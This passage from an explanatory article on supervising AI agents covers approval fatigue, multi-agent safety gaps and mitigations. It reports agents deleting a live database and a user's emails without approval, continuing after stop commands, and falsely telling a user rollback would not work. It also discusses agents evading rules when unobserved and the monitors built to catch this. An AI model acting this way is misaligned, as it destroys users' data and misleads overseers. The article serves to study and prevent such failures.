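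The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work. He recovered the data anyway. Replit's documentation stated that a rollback also reverses database changes, according to the technology news site The Stack.

Lemkin never approved the deletion, but he had asked the agent to build an application with a database, which required permission to run database commands. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that oversight often fails because people approve tasks or single operations, while the harm comes from the overall outcome. A record of 47 approved operations doesn't show that anyone approved their combined result.

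Having to approve each command would have helped Lemkin only if he could tell what it would do. The command that deletes a table looks the same whether the table is a disposable test copy or the company's only customer list. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action.

People also stop reading approval requests when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

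Letting users write their own rules doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in a simulated workday decided in advance what an agent could do freely, what it had to ask about and what it could never do. Agents still took 148 actions beyond their task, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

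Of 35 participants, 23 chose to be asked about actions involving private data. In that test, a complete ban would have blocked every unauthorised use without blocking anything the task required. Real work is rarely so clear-cut, but when a task never needs a certain kind of access, removing that access is safer than asking the user each time.

Replit's response also went beyond approval requests. Its chief executive announced that it would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve rollbacks and add a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code.

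### When several agents share a job

Dividing a job among agents can leave none of them responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same Claude model. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, and the manager split the job into eight parts.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis, and meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average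 of $1,445, even if every treated patient has sepsis.

Teams often missed far more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did, and with Claude Opus 4.7 the share was 36 points lower. With two less capable models, the difference was 5 points or less. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a model's results alone, or in a team on a different task, are a poor guide to how a team will do.

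Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Differences in the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the news task.

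In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer was responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the code. More communication didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

A supervisor therefore can't just check that each of the eight parts is correct. One agent or person should test the assembled result and have the authority to repair it. The study used only Claude models and tasks with deliberately conflicting goals, so teams doing ordinary jobs may have smaller problems.

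### Which measures help, and what do they cost?

The table compares five measures. The first three help prevent or find errors, while the last two mainly limit the damage.

| Measure | Weakness it mainly addresses | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Missed requirements | An interruption, and a delay if the supervisor is busy | The plan may leave out the same requirement as the instruction |
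| Written assumptions | Outdated working model | Extra computation and reading time | The agent can list only the assumptions it recognises |
| Independent tests | Uncorrected errors | Expert time to write and maintain them | They cover only what somebody thought to test |
| Reversible actions | Damage from all three | Backups, test copies and slower release | Nobody can unsend an email or undo harm to a patient |
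| Narrower permissions | Damage from all three | Set-up time and some blocked legitimate work | The agent can still do permitted work badly |

#### Checkpoints and written assumptions

The experiments on when to supply missing information showed that a checkpoint is most useful before the agent has built much on a wrong goal. A plan alone may reveal little, since plan mode didn't help agents find unstated requirements. The clinic should therefore ask the agent what it has learned from the patient records and the old code, as well as what it intends to do.

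A written list of assumptions takes little effort to produce, and the supervisor can check it in a few minutes. It works best if every entry includes its source, such as a file or a message from the user. An entry such as "All patients are in the clinic's time zone" with no source would stand out as a guess. The list should also be easy to compare with the job's purpose. Mittal and colleagues recommend that software organise an agent's activity by goals, because a long chronological record leaves the user to work out what each step was for.

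#### Independent tests

Independent tests take more work because someone other than the agent has to decide what the right result is. For the clinic, the first test might book an appointment for a patient two time zones away and compare the time in the confirmation with one worked out by hand. The second might run every reminder script against the renamed table. An agent that writes both the code and the tests may make the same mistake in both.

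#### Reversible actions and permissions

The clinic's agent could work on a copy of the database and have no permission to change the live one or send messages to patients. The agent might still overlook the time zones, but the supervisor could find the error before any patient saw it. Making actions reversible is especially useful for mistakes that nobody can anticipate, provided somebody notices them in time.

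An agent's permissions should be based on what the job requires. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users specify whether they are refusing a single action or ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that can't delete a file one way may try another.

Approval requests remain useful for a few serious actions, such as moving the new system into live use. With fewer requests, the supervisor has more time to read each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several alternatives to approving every action, including reviewing plans in advance and flagging irreversible actions.

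These measures work best together. A small task on a disposable copy may need only a quick look at the result, but a change to patients' appointments justifies an early checkpoint, independent tests and a backup, because one error could affect hundreds of people before anyone complains.

### Was it a mistake or a deliberate deviation?

A researcher at Meta asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting large numbers of messages and continued after she sent several commands to stop. Huang writes that the agent's memory system had dropped the original instruction, which suggests that the agent was not deliberately disobeying her, although it looked that way. Goldman reports in *The messy reality of running AI agents* that the same set-up had worked for weeks with a test inbox.

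An honest mistake here means the agent lost, misread or never found a requirement. A deliberate deviation means it took the requirement into account and violated it anyway, for example to finish the task or get a higher score. In both cases, the supervisor may see only a forbidden action or a false report of success. In the email case, the lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting messages, but not why it continued after the commands to stop.

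The record of the run can help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate deviation. If shortening the context removed the rule, a mistake is more likely. If the rule was still there and the agent looked for a way around it or concealed what it had done, deliberate deviation is more likely. The rule's presence alone doesn't show that the deviation was deliberate, since agents also overlook facts in their context.

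Rerunning the task with a reminder just before the critical step gives another clue. If the agent then follows the rule, it may have lost track of the rule the first time. But an agent that breaks rules only when it is unlikely to be noticed might also comply after a reminder. The agent's own explanation is even weaker evidence. Replit's agent said it had panicked, but a model can write a plausible explanation whatever the actual cause was.

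The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Developers can address a mistake by keeping important rules where the harness won't delete them, repeating them at critical steps, or training the model to remember them. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training a model to remember them better kept it within its limits for longer.

When an agent knows a rule and violates it, supervisors need limits that the agent can't change, monitoring that it can't switch off, and an investigation of whether training rewarded the behaviour. A better memory doesn't prevent such violations. OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

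A supervisor who doesn't yet know the cause should stop the agent, remove its access and restore the data from a backup, since these steps work in either case. The supervisor should also save the full record before restarting the agent or rewriting its instructions, or the evidence needed to choose the right remedy may be lost.
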